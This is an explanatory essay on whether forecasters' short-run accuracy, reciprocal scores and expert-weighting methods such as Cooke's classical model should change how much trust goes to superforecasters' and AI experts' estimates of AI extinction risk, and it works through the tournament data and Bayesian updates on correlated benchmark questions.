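Selection could also have favoured the experts. Some people probably began to study AI risk because they noticed early how quickly AI was improving, which would make them both more accurate about its speed and more worried about it. Others may have come for reasons of temperament, though neither group took a personality test. A commenter on the institute's announcement guessed that experts willing to spend months in an unusual tournament would be more open to strange ideas than most people, and that those who worried about AI would be more anxious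 by nature. In the later collaboration, sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and spent longer on each question, which the Forecasting Research Institute thinks may reflect greater conscientiousness.

### When expecting little change is a good rule

Even if superforecasters do expect less change than other people, the habit may help them on some questions and hurt them on others. A sensible forecaster starts by assuming that a steadily rising quantity will keep rising and that a rare disaster won't happen. Someone who always expects next year to resemble this year will therefore be badly wrong about AI test scores but nearly always right about nuclear war.

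The tournament contained both kinds of question. Many of them suited rules that predict no change or a continuing trend, and individual forecasters failed to beat those rules. A cautious forecaster could therefore score well overall and still fail on AI, where progress was fast. So the missed AI forecasts show that caution was the wrong approach to AI benchmarks, but not that it is wrong for disasters.

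An AI extinction estimate depends on two questions. The first is whether people will build very powerful AI this century. This is largely a question about trends, so a habit of expecting little change will make the probability too low. The second is whether such AI would then kill everyone. Sceptics see this as a question about a rare disaster, and the same habit has served forecasters well on such questions. The concerned group disagrees, arguing that if a more intelligent species usually drives out less intelligent ones, human extinction would be the normal result of building such AI, and humanity's survival so far would not be reassuring.

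## How short-run accuracy related to risk estimates in the tournament

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped to find out whether the people who forecast best over two years also agreed about extinction. If they did, a reader could rely on their estimates. The 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 gave the organisers a first chance to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

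On the correlation scale of −1 to 1, a clearly positive value would have meant that more accurate participants tended to see more risk, and a clearly negative value that they tended to see less. The correlation was near zero, so it is not evidence for or against the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate.

### How the institute compared participants

Participants forecast prices in dollars, test scores in per cent and whether certain events would happen, so their raw errors can't be added together. The institute instead reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had built a score of this kind for an earlier experiment in *Reciprocal Scoring*. For each question, they squared the distance between a person's median forecast and the true value, subtracted a comparison group's average squared error, and divided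 by the standard deviation of that group's squared errors. They then averaged the results across questions and rescaled that average in the same way. If the comparison group's squared errors on a question average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, someone with a squared error of 3 gets −0.5, or half a standard deviation better than average.

The institute also sorted participants by accuracy into four equal groups, or quartiles, and compared their median risk estimates. It calculated a 95% interval for each median by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the quartile's members and measuring how much the median varies. These intervals can be wide. With 169 participants, each quartile has about 42 members. If their estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 times the median, so one quartile's median could easily be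 twice another's without the difference being clearly more than chance.

The institute's summary does not include a separate correlation between accuracy on AI questions and risk estimates. The closest evidence is a remark by Karger, in a 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, about forecasts of the cost of the most expensive AI training run. The experts expected about $65 million, which already looked too low, and Karger thought the superforecasters would be further off. But he did not think that, even among the experts, those who forecast higher and lower costs disagreed much about risk.

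### Why a flat result was likely

Karger had predicted a "muddy picture" a year before the results came out. The participants most and least worried about AI had given similar short-run forecasts, so their accuracy scores would be similar whatever happened. If the worried group expects a test score of 52, the unworried group expects 50 and the result is 80, both are badly wrong, and the two-point gap between them is much smaller than the ordinary differences between individuals.

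A near-zero correlation was therefore likely whichever side is right about extinction, so it is poor evidence for either. Karger's explanation is that the short-run questions concern specific indicators, while the risk by 2100 depends on how AI spreads through the economy and how regulators respond over decades. Economists still don't know how much the internet contributed to growth in the past 30 years, even though they have the data. Karger called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to reveal who was right.

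### High estimates and accurate estimates

The correlation measures whether forecasters with better short-run accuracy gave higher or lower risk estimates, not whether their estimates were closer to the right answer. Suppose the right estimate is 1%. Five forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions say 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 2%, while five who were inaccurate say 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. Both groups have a median of 1%, and accuracy has no correlation with how high a person's estimate ranks. But the accurate forecasters are all within a factor of two of the right answer, while four of the inaccurate ones are off by a factor of ten or more. Short-run accuracy would then be an excellent guide to whose extinction estimates to trust, even though the institute's analysis would have shown no correlation.

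The analysis also pools questions about AI with questions about climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Only four of the 38 questions concerned the AI tests on which superforecasters did so badly. Suppose accuracy on those four had a correlation of 0.3 with the AI extinction estimate, and accuracy on the other 34 had none. If scores on different questions were also uncorrelated and had equal variance, the correlation for all 38 would be 0.3 × √(4/38), or about 0.10.

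Some of the questions may have cancelled each other out. People who expected fast technological change did relatively well on AI and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture. If those people also tend to see more risk from AI, higher risk estimates would go with better accuracy on the AI questions and worse accuracy on the climate questions, and the average correlation could be close to zero.

The pooled correlation doesn't isolate forecasters' records on AI, so it isn't evidence for or against weighting them by those records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats knowing which kinds of forecaster best predict AI progress as a key input for weighting their longer-range forecasts. It also describes extending track-record weights to long-range questions as an open problem.

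The argument for a discount is based on comparing superforecasters with AI experts as groups, whereas the institute's correlation compares individuals. Even if accuracy on AI were unrelated to risk estimates within each group, the experts could still be more accurate about AI on average and also more worried, which is the pattern the argument relies on. This difference in AI accuracy is barely visible in the pooled scores, because the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. But a comparison of two groups is also weak evidence. They differ in training, profession and social circle as well as in their AI forecasts, and any of these could explain why one group is more worried.

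### How noise hides a correlation

A participant's score over a few dozen questions is partly skill and partly luck, and luck has nothing to do with views on extinction. Statisticians call the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill the "reliability" of the scores. If everyone answered a second, similar set of questions, the reliability would be the correlation one should expect between the two sets of scores. Treating the risk estimates as free of random error, the correlation that researchers observe is:

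r(observed) = r(true) × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.3, the square root is 0.55, so only a little over half of the true correlation survives.

Researchers then have to distinguish the remaining correlation from chance. If the true correlation is zero and *n* people take part, the observed correlation will fall within about 1.96 / √(n − 1) of zero 95% of the time. That margin is 0.15 for 169 people and would be 0.20 for 100. Dividing 0.15 by the square root of the reliability gives the true correlation that would, on average, only just reach significance.

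| Reliability of the accuracy scores | Share of the true correlation that survives | True correlation that would show up as 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 55% | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 0.47 |

At a reliability of 0.3, the institute would miss a true correlation of 0.27 about half the time, because the observed value would fall below 0.15 that often. The true correlation would have to be about 0.39 for the institute to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Random error in the risk estimates would raise these figures.

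The reliability of 0.3 is an assumption, but a plausible one. For an average over *k* questions, reliability is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where *r* is the typical correlation between people's scores on any two questions. With 38 questions, a reliability of 0.3 requires *r* to be about 0.011. That is very low, but many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and nearly everyone does well on those. Participants also answered only a random selection of the short-run questions unless they chose to do more. With the same *r*, the score of someone who answered 19 of the 38 would have a reliability of only about 0.17.

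Comparing only skilled people weakens the correlation further. Suppose skill and risk estimates had a correlation of 0.4 in the general population, and skill varied half as much among tournament participants. The correlation among participants would fall to about 0.21, and at a reliability of 0.3 researchers would observe about 0.12. But this is a weaker reason than noise to discount the flat result, because someone choosing between superforecasters and experts wants to know how skill relates to risk estimates among skilled people, not in the general population.

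The range of risk estimates may also have been narrower because some people at both extremes stayed away. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried experts preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. A narrower range would make any link between risk estimates and accuracy harder to find.

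None of this is evidence that a hidden correlation exists, and even one of 0.27 would be too weak to explain much of the disagreement between the groups. If individual estimates again have a standard deviation of a factor of ten, each extra standard deviation of skill would go with an estimate 10^0.27, or 1.9, times as high. An eightfold gap in risk estimates would then require a skill gap of 3.3 standard deviations. At a reliability of 0.3, that is a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations in accuracy scores, which is as far as the educated public trailed the median participant. The tournament's own groups were at most 0.18 standard deviations apart. They differed more on AI questions alone, and the pooled result can't exclude a stronger link between accuracy and risk estimates there.

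### Predicting other people's answers

The tournament's second measure of skill, reciprocal scoring, didn't require waiting for an outcome. It rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and organisers used it for questions about dates after 2030. Hadshar reports that in both groups, the people who did this best tended to give lower risk estimates. The table compares each group's median estimate with that of its top fifth.

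| Estimate for 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Top fifth (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

The extinction estimates of the best predictors in the two groups differ by less than a factor of three, compared with a factor of eight for the full groups, and the top experts' median is below that of the superforecasters as a whole. If skill at predicting other people goes with good judgement about the future, a reader should lower the extinction estimate, whereas critics of the superforecasters usually want it raised. However, the top experts' median of 0.24% is unreliable because there are only five of them, so it is a single person's answer.

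The theory behind reciprocal scoring gives some reason to take the pattern seriously. In the model that Karger and colleagues used in 2021, each forecaster does research that gives an imperfect but unbiased indication of the truth. Since everyone else is doing the same, a forecaster's best guess about the truth is also the best guess about what others will say, so a prize for predicting others rewards research. Forecasters could also win the prize by all giving the same lazy answer, such as zero deaths from pandemics in the next century. But if they know that at least one person will work hard and answer honestly, they have to work hard too in order to match that person.

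Karger and colleagues tested this incentive in June 2021, in the experiment with members of the public mentioned earlier. After exclusions, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group in which $100 prizes went to those closest to the truth, to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. On the standardised error score, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for those aiming at the truth, −0.52 for those aiming at the superforecasters and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts instead of the midpoint, those aiming at the truth did slightly better than those aiming at the superforecasters, at −0.61 against −0.51.

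All of these questions were about events less than a month away. Hadshar mentions evidence that people who are better at predicting skilled forecasters' answers (those with higher reciprocal scores) are also more accurate over short periods, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades.

The assumption that forecasters' errors are unbiased also looks doubtful for AI. Karger and colleagues argued that participants need not expect bias from a panel with a strong track record, but the superforecasters' AI forecasts were consistently too low. Participants can predict the forecasts of a panel with a shared bias only if they have the same bias or know about it.

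A related problem is that the panel may lack information. A forecaster who has found an obscure but important article should ignore it when predicting the answers of people who probably haven't read it. The researchers' remedy was to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But their chances aren't independent if they read the same things. In the tournament's first stage, the 89 superforecasters apparently didn't account for Minerva, the model that had just set a record on MATH, although it was public. An expert who knew about Minerva would have predicted their answers best by ignoring it.

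Hadshar also objects that superforecasters may have done well at reciprocal scoring because they knew their friends' opinions, without having any deeper insight into AI. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

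Familiarity explains the difference between the groups better than it explains why the best predictors among the experts were less worried than other experts. It might contribute to the difference among experts too, since an expert who spends time with superforecasters could both predict their answers and pick up their outlook. The habit of assuming that others agree may also have lowered scores more for people who saw a high risk. If the tournament scored predictions by squared distance, as the 2021 paper proposed, someone who put the risk at 0.1% and expected the experts to agree would have missed the experts' 3% by 2.9 points. Someone who put it at 20% and made the same assumption would have missed by 17 points, for a penalty over 30 times as large.

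The resolved AI questions give a further reason for doubt. Superforecasters were better than experts at reciprocal scoring but worse at forecasting the AI tests, so at least between these two groups, being better at predicting other people's forecasts did not mean being better at predicting AI progress.

### A survey on digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025) looked for the same kind of link in a smaller survey on another speculative subject. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants also predicted their own expertise group's median answers to two questions, about when such digital minds would arrive and how many people would believe in them. The researchers compared the accuracy of each participant's predictions with their answers to the rest of the survey.

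The researchers calculated about 50 correlations, and four were significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce two or three. None met the stricter 0.1% threshold the researchers used to account for the number of tests. Accurate forecasters were about as likely as others to think that digital minds are possible (a correlation of 0.02), and only slightly more likely to expect them by 2100 (0.13, not significant).

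The exception was speed, which participants predicted by estimating how long after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare (the capacity to benefit or suffer harm) as various numbers of humans. Better predictors expected this to happen sooner, with correlations of −0.18 for a thousand humans, −0.29 for a million, −0.34 for a billion and −0.37 for a trillion. For a billion humans, the median estimate was two years among the top quarter of predictors and five years among all participants. These four correlations are weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because someone who expects fast growth will give low answers to all four questions.

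If the pattern is real, it is evidence against a general rule that people who understand others' views expect less dramatic change. In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' views saw less risk, while in the survey the best predictors expected faster growth. But the survey was a weaker test, partly because it measured skill with only two questions. The reported significance levels also imply that only about 50 people entered these correlations, which gives a margin of error of about 0.28, compared with 0.15 in the tournament.

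Caviola and Saad add that good predictors may have just guessed who else was taking the survey. Most participants reported some connection to effective altruism or neighbouring communities, where people tend to take digital minds seriously, and knowing this would have helped in predicting their answers. But participants with closer ties to those communities did not predict better (the correlation was −0.12 and not significant).

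## Whether accuracy carries over to distant and unprecedented events

In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy over two years had no clear relation to how high they estimated the risk. Nobody can score forecasters on human extinction, so evidence from elsewhere can only help by analogy. But researchers have checked some forecasts made 25 years ahead, and risk analysts have spent decades weighting experts by their answers to test questions.

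### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists for quick forecasts about world politics 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock chose events that are uncommon and slow to develop, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

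The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. "Experts" are people who had made a career of the topic or written about it.

| Topic and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Always predicting no change | Always predicting the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
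| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the actual frequency of the events being forecast. The nuclear experts still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to changes that occurred within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Expertise made no difference on border questions, where everyone's accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast with longer horizons as it did on nuclear questions.

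So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But the nuclear result is fragile because it depends on only India, Pakistan and North Korea. It is also weaker evidence than it seems that early accuracy predicts later accuracy, because Pakistan's 1998 tests counted towards the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997. Anyone who did well on Pakistan at five years was almost bound to do well at 25. None of the generalists were superforecasters, because the category didn't yet exist.

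In 1997, participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, the study's nearest equivalent to an extinction question. The nuclear experts said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the other participants said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same answers for the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so the experts' better record doesn't help in choosing a long-range estimate.

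Tetlock and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. The experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better). When the best forecasters are more dismissive of a catastrophe than other people, as superforecasters are about AI, they will look more accurate every year until it happens.

People who expected nuclear weapons to spread did not see much more risk of nuclear war, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.15 depending on the horizon. This resembles the finding that people's forecasts of near-term AI progress are only weakly related to how much danger they see in AI. But the study had only 34 people, so it could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3.

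### How far superforecasters' skill reaches

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for usable evidence on the accuracy of older long-range forecasts and found very little. Many predictions were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Most predictions came with no probability, so we can't tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was overconfident. Few studies compared forecasters with a simple rule or rewarded them for accuracy. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, expecting it to share several of these limitations, and found more once it was finished.

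The evidence on superforecasters is better but covers much shorter periods. Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions had horizons of one to six months. A footnote in Muehlhauser's review, which Open Philanthropy published, describes an unpublished chart of how well the project's forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and were roughly as accurate as at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods.

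Commenters on *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a forum discussion of the review, replied that the shape of such a curve depends on the questions. Suppose a region has a 0.2% chance of a large earthquake each day, and forecasters are asked whether one will occur by a certain date. A year beforehand, a forecaster should give a 48% chance that none will. If eleven months pass without one, that rises to 94%. The later forecast looks better only because less time remains, even though the forecaster has become no better at predicting earthquakes. A flat curve could likewise mean that the questions were easy at every horizon.

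Skill could also fail to carry over from one subject to another. Tetlock and colleagues cite research in which selecting superforecasters improved accuracy by 25% to 40% and training forecasters improved it by 8% to 12%, but all of that research concerned short-range forecasts. The 2022 tournament tested superforecasters on unfamiliar subjects. They matched the specialists overall but fell behind on AI, so their skill carried over, but unevenly.

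### Cooke's method for weighting experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, has a formal method for using experts' track records to decide how much weight to give their judgments. His "classical model" dates from 1988, and analysts have since used it on volcanoes, public health, banking and nuclear safety. As Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*, each expert answers two kinds of questions. Target questions are ones a decision-maker needs answered but nobody can yet check. Test questions come from the same field, and the analysts already know the answers or soon will. For every quantity, experts give a median and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

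The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's stated probabilities are, given the answers to the test questions. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers ten questions, about one true value should fall outside their 90% ranges. Three or more would fall outside 7% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. The model's calibration score is a probability of this kind, but it also accounts for how many true values lie above and below the expert's medians.

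The information score rewards narrow ranges. If the question is what share of a population has been exposed to some hazard, a range of 5% to 10% is more useful than one of 3% to 90%, provided the expert is well calibrated. The weight is then:

weight = calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off

The analyst rescales the weights to add up to one. Within a study, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so calibration mostly determines the weights. Overconfident experts therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

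In a study of the North American Great Lakes, nine experts estimated how much damage invasive species had done to fishing and other uses of the lakes. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and the model gave seven of the nine no weight. Weighting all nine equally produced nearly the same median estimates, but the ranges were 34% wider on average.

Analysts can rarely check answers to the target questions, so they test the method by calculating weights from some of the test questions and scoring the weighted combination on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the weights made no difference.

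The improvement came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. The improvement may therefore not carry over to extinction forecasts, because each forecaster gives a single probability and there is no range to narrow.

Some researchers found weaker results. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

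Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so a simple weighting by success weights them equally, and the combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%, even though the result to be predicted is the missing tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The objection is sound for this example, but Cooke invented the model and co-wrote much of the evidence in its favour, so the critics' results also deserve some weight.

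Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, also criticised the model, and were criticised in a reply in the same journal for ignoring a large body of public data on experts' performance. Later data suggest that weighting experts by performance has a real but limited benefit. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that combining experts' whole distributions with equal weights improved point forecasts by 46% over simply averaging their medians, and that adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from using the experts' stated uncertainty.

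### Benchmark scores as test questions

The model works only if the test questions resemble the target questions. Colson and Cooke warn against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than anyone else and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field. Goldman similarly requires that a track record come from the same domain and be supported by some data.

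In the Great Lakes study, the test questions very closely resembled the target questions. One test question asked how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006, and the target questions asked what the catch would be in 2025 and what it would have been without the invaders. The tournament's equivalent would be to weight forecasts of 2030 test scores by forecasters' accuracy on 2024 test scores. The arrival date of AGI has less in common with those 2024 questions, and extinction has much less still.

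Benchmark questions test forecasters better than almanac questions do, since answering them well takes some knowledge of AI. But they only test forecasts of how soon powerful AI will arrive, not of the later steps to extinction. Questions about serious AI accidents and how companies and governments respond to them would be better tests. Colson and Cooke note that if an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, there may be no expertise in predicting it. AI extinction risk depends on the behaviour of developers, governments and perhaps criminals, so even well-chosen test questions might not identify anyone whose forecasts deserve extra weight.

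There are also too few benchmark questions. A typical study with the classical model has about ten test questions, and weights calculated from only a few are unstable. The tournament has four on AI performance. By Cooke's standards, they would be a poor basis for taking weight away from superforecasters on extinction or giving it to the experts.

### The claim that nobody can measure skill at rare events

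Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that no track record can validate an estimate of extinction from AI. If a forecaster with a superb record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to take the prediction more seriously. They say extinction from AI is just as unlike anything that forecasters have been scored on.

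Forecasters estimating the risk of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a reliable theory to calculate from, so their estimates are what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Insurers, by contrast, have records of past accidents. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, using physics to estimate the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scores can't reveal errors about very unlikely events. In their example, two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that he gives 1% for anything less likely than that, which overstates the rarest risks. They estimate that the first forecaster would need about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score. With a logarithmic score,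 which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, he would still need about a hundred million.

Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference on rare ones. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough.

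Telling the superforecasters' 0.38% from the experts' 3% would be easier still. Suppose superforecasters gave each of 200 unrelated events a 0.38% chance and experts gave each a 3% chance. Three or more of the events would happen 94% of the time if the experts were right, but only 4% of the time if the superforecasters were right. A tournament could include 200 questions, but it could not make them resemble extinction from AI. The alien-landing argument therefore still holds, even though the argument about scoring is weaker than it first appears.

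A commenter on the essay points out that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know what would increase it. They also set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, on the grounds that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI. That may be a reasonable rule for governments, which have to justify limits on people's freedom, but it doesn't help someone who just wants to know how likely extinction is.

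People who refuse to name a probability still have to make decisions. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting as if the risk were very small. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence behind these estimates and recommends that analysts ask experts to describe their uncertainty in other ways as well as with probabilities.

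If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, superforecasters' success with elections was never a reason to trust their 0.38% estimate of AI extinction risk, so their missed AI forecasts are no reason to trust it less. On their view, anyone who believes the estimate because of that success should stop, and this would be true even if superforecasters had predicted every AI benchmark perfectly.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite hold to this themselves. They say that anyone using the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters beat subject experts. But that research covered the kinds of event they consider too different from extinction to be informative, and its finding has exceptions, such as the nuclear experts. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. By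 their own reasoning, then, the superforecasters' misses count against the superforecasters' predictions of when powerful AI will arrive, which is one part of an extinction estimate.

### Small probabilities and the format of the question

Apart from anyone's forecasting record, the 0.38% is also weak because estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the public survey mentioned earlier, asking for odds instead of a percentage lowered college graduates' estimates by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 1% and one in 100 million. People whose answers change that much with the format probably have no particular number in mind.

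Superforecasters are probably steadier, and Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that the best forecasters distinguish more degrees of uncertainty than others do. But that evidence comes from geopolitical questions, on which forecasters rarely need to choose between 0.4% and 0.04%, and nobody has reported a test of superforecasters with both formats. If the format affected them only a sixth as much as the public, measured in orders of magnitude, their estimate would still shift by a factor of nearly ten, which is larger than the eightfold gap between them and the AI experts.

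Tetlock's older study shows how a response scale can hide such a gap. Participants had to choose from 0, 10%, 20% and so on, and Tetlock told them to round down anything closer to 0 than to 10%, so 0.38% and 3% would both have been rounded to zero. Participants answered zero 65% of the time.

Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the middle half of the AI experts' extinction estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, so at least a quarter of the experts were below the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. Averaging the estimates won't necessarily fix this. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that extreme errors are so common among experts that averages may never stabilize as more people are added. Extreme answers affect the tournament's medians less, but a median can't correct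 for a question format that biases everyone's answers in the same direction.

None of this is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate, and asking for odds instead of percentages might lower it. Since both groups answered in percentages, the finding that experts see several times more risk is probably more reliable than either group's figure. But halving the weight on superforecasters, from 50% to 25%, raises the combined estimate by less than a factor of two under either averaging rule, and the superforecasters' 0.38% could easily have differed by more than that in another format.

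## How to update on a few correlated questions

Most of the questions from the eight-week adversarial collaboration will resolve in 2030 and will show whether the sceptics or the concerned participants forecast AI better. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should change anyone's trust in the two sides' estimates for 2100. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament already raise the same problem. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can turn those results into a change in how much weight to give the long-range estimates, although several of the inputs are guesses.

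### The likelihood ratio

Written in odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability another gave it. If Ann gives rain a 60% chance, Bob gives it 20%, and it rains, the ratio is 3 to 1 in Ann's favour. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now be 75% confident in Ann's forecast over Bob's.

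On the tournament's AI questions, the ratios in favour of the experts were 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Mathematical Olympiad. If the questions were independent, each group's probability for the whole set of results would be the product of its four forecasts:

Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.0020

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031

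The experts gave the full set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who started at even odds would end up more than 98% confident that the experts' view of AI progress was the better of the two. The experts' view could still be poor, since they gave those results only a 1 in 500 chance.

Even if the questions were independent, a likelihood ratio of 65 may be too high. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the "achieved outcomes" on the three benchmarks, which could mean the chance of reaching at least the actual score. A likelihood ratio should compare the probability each group placed close to that score. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of the same width, the heights of the curves at the actual scores would give a ratio of about 21 to 1. The calculations below use 65, which is less favourable to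 the superforecasters.

### Four questions that count as fewer

The four questions were correlated because they all depended on the same progress in language models. A new model that is better at mathematics is usually also better at exams and at reading long texts. Anyone who expected language models to improve slowly was therefore likely to be wrong on all four questions, so the fourth miss adds little evidence to the first three.

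The effective number of questions is how many independent questions a correlated set is worth as evidence. For *n* questions with a correlation of ρ between each pair, it is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from how averaging reduces random error. The average of *n* independent measurements has 1/*n* the variance of a single measurement, but if the measurements tend to be off in the same direction, their errors cancel less. For example, a pollster learns less from four people in one household than from four strangers.

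We can adjust the likelihood ratio by taking its natural logarithm, dividing by four to get the average evidence per question, and multiplying by the effective number of questions. With ρ = 0.6, the effective number is 4 / 2.8, or about 1.43. The natural logarithm of 65 is 4.17, so the average is 1.04 per question. Multiplying by 1.43 gives 1.49, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.4.

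| Correlation between questions | Effective number | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

Nobody has measured the correlation, and 0.6 is only a plausible guess. But raising the correlation from 0 to 0.4 cuts the ratio by a factor of ten, while raising it from 0.4 to 1 cuts the ratio by only a further factor of 2.3.

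More questions of the same kind would hardly help. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.6, even 100 benchmark questions would count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones. The same limit applies to correlated forecasters. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and describes the upper bounds as "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains why an extra expert whose views correlate with those of the existing experts usually adds very little. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds that in a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters, averaging more of them improves accuracy, but each addition helps less.

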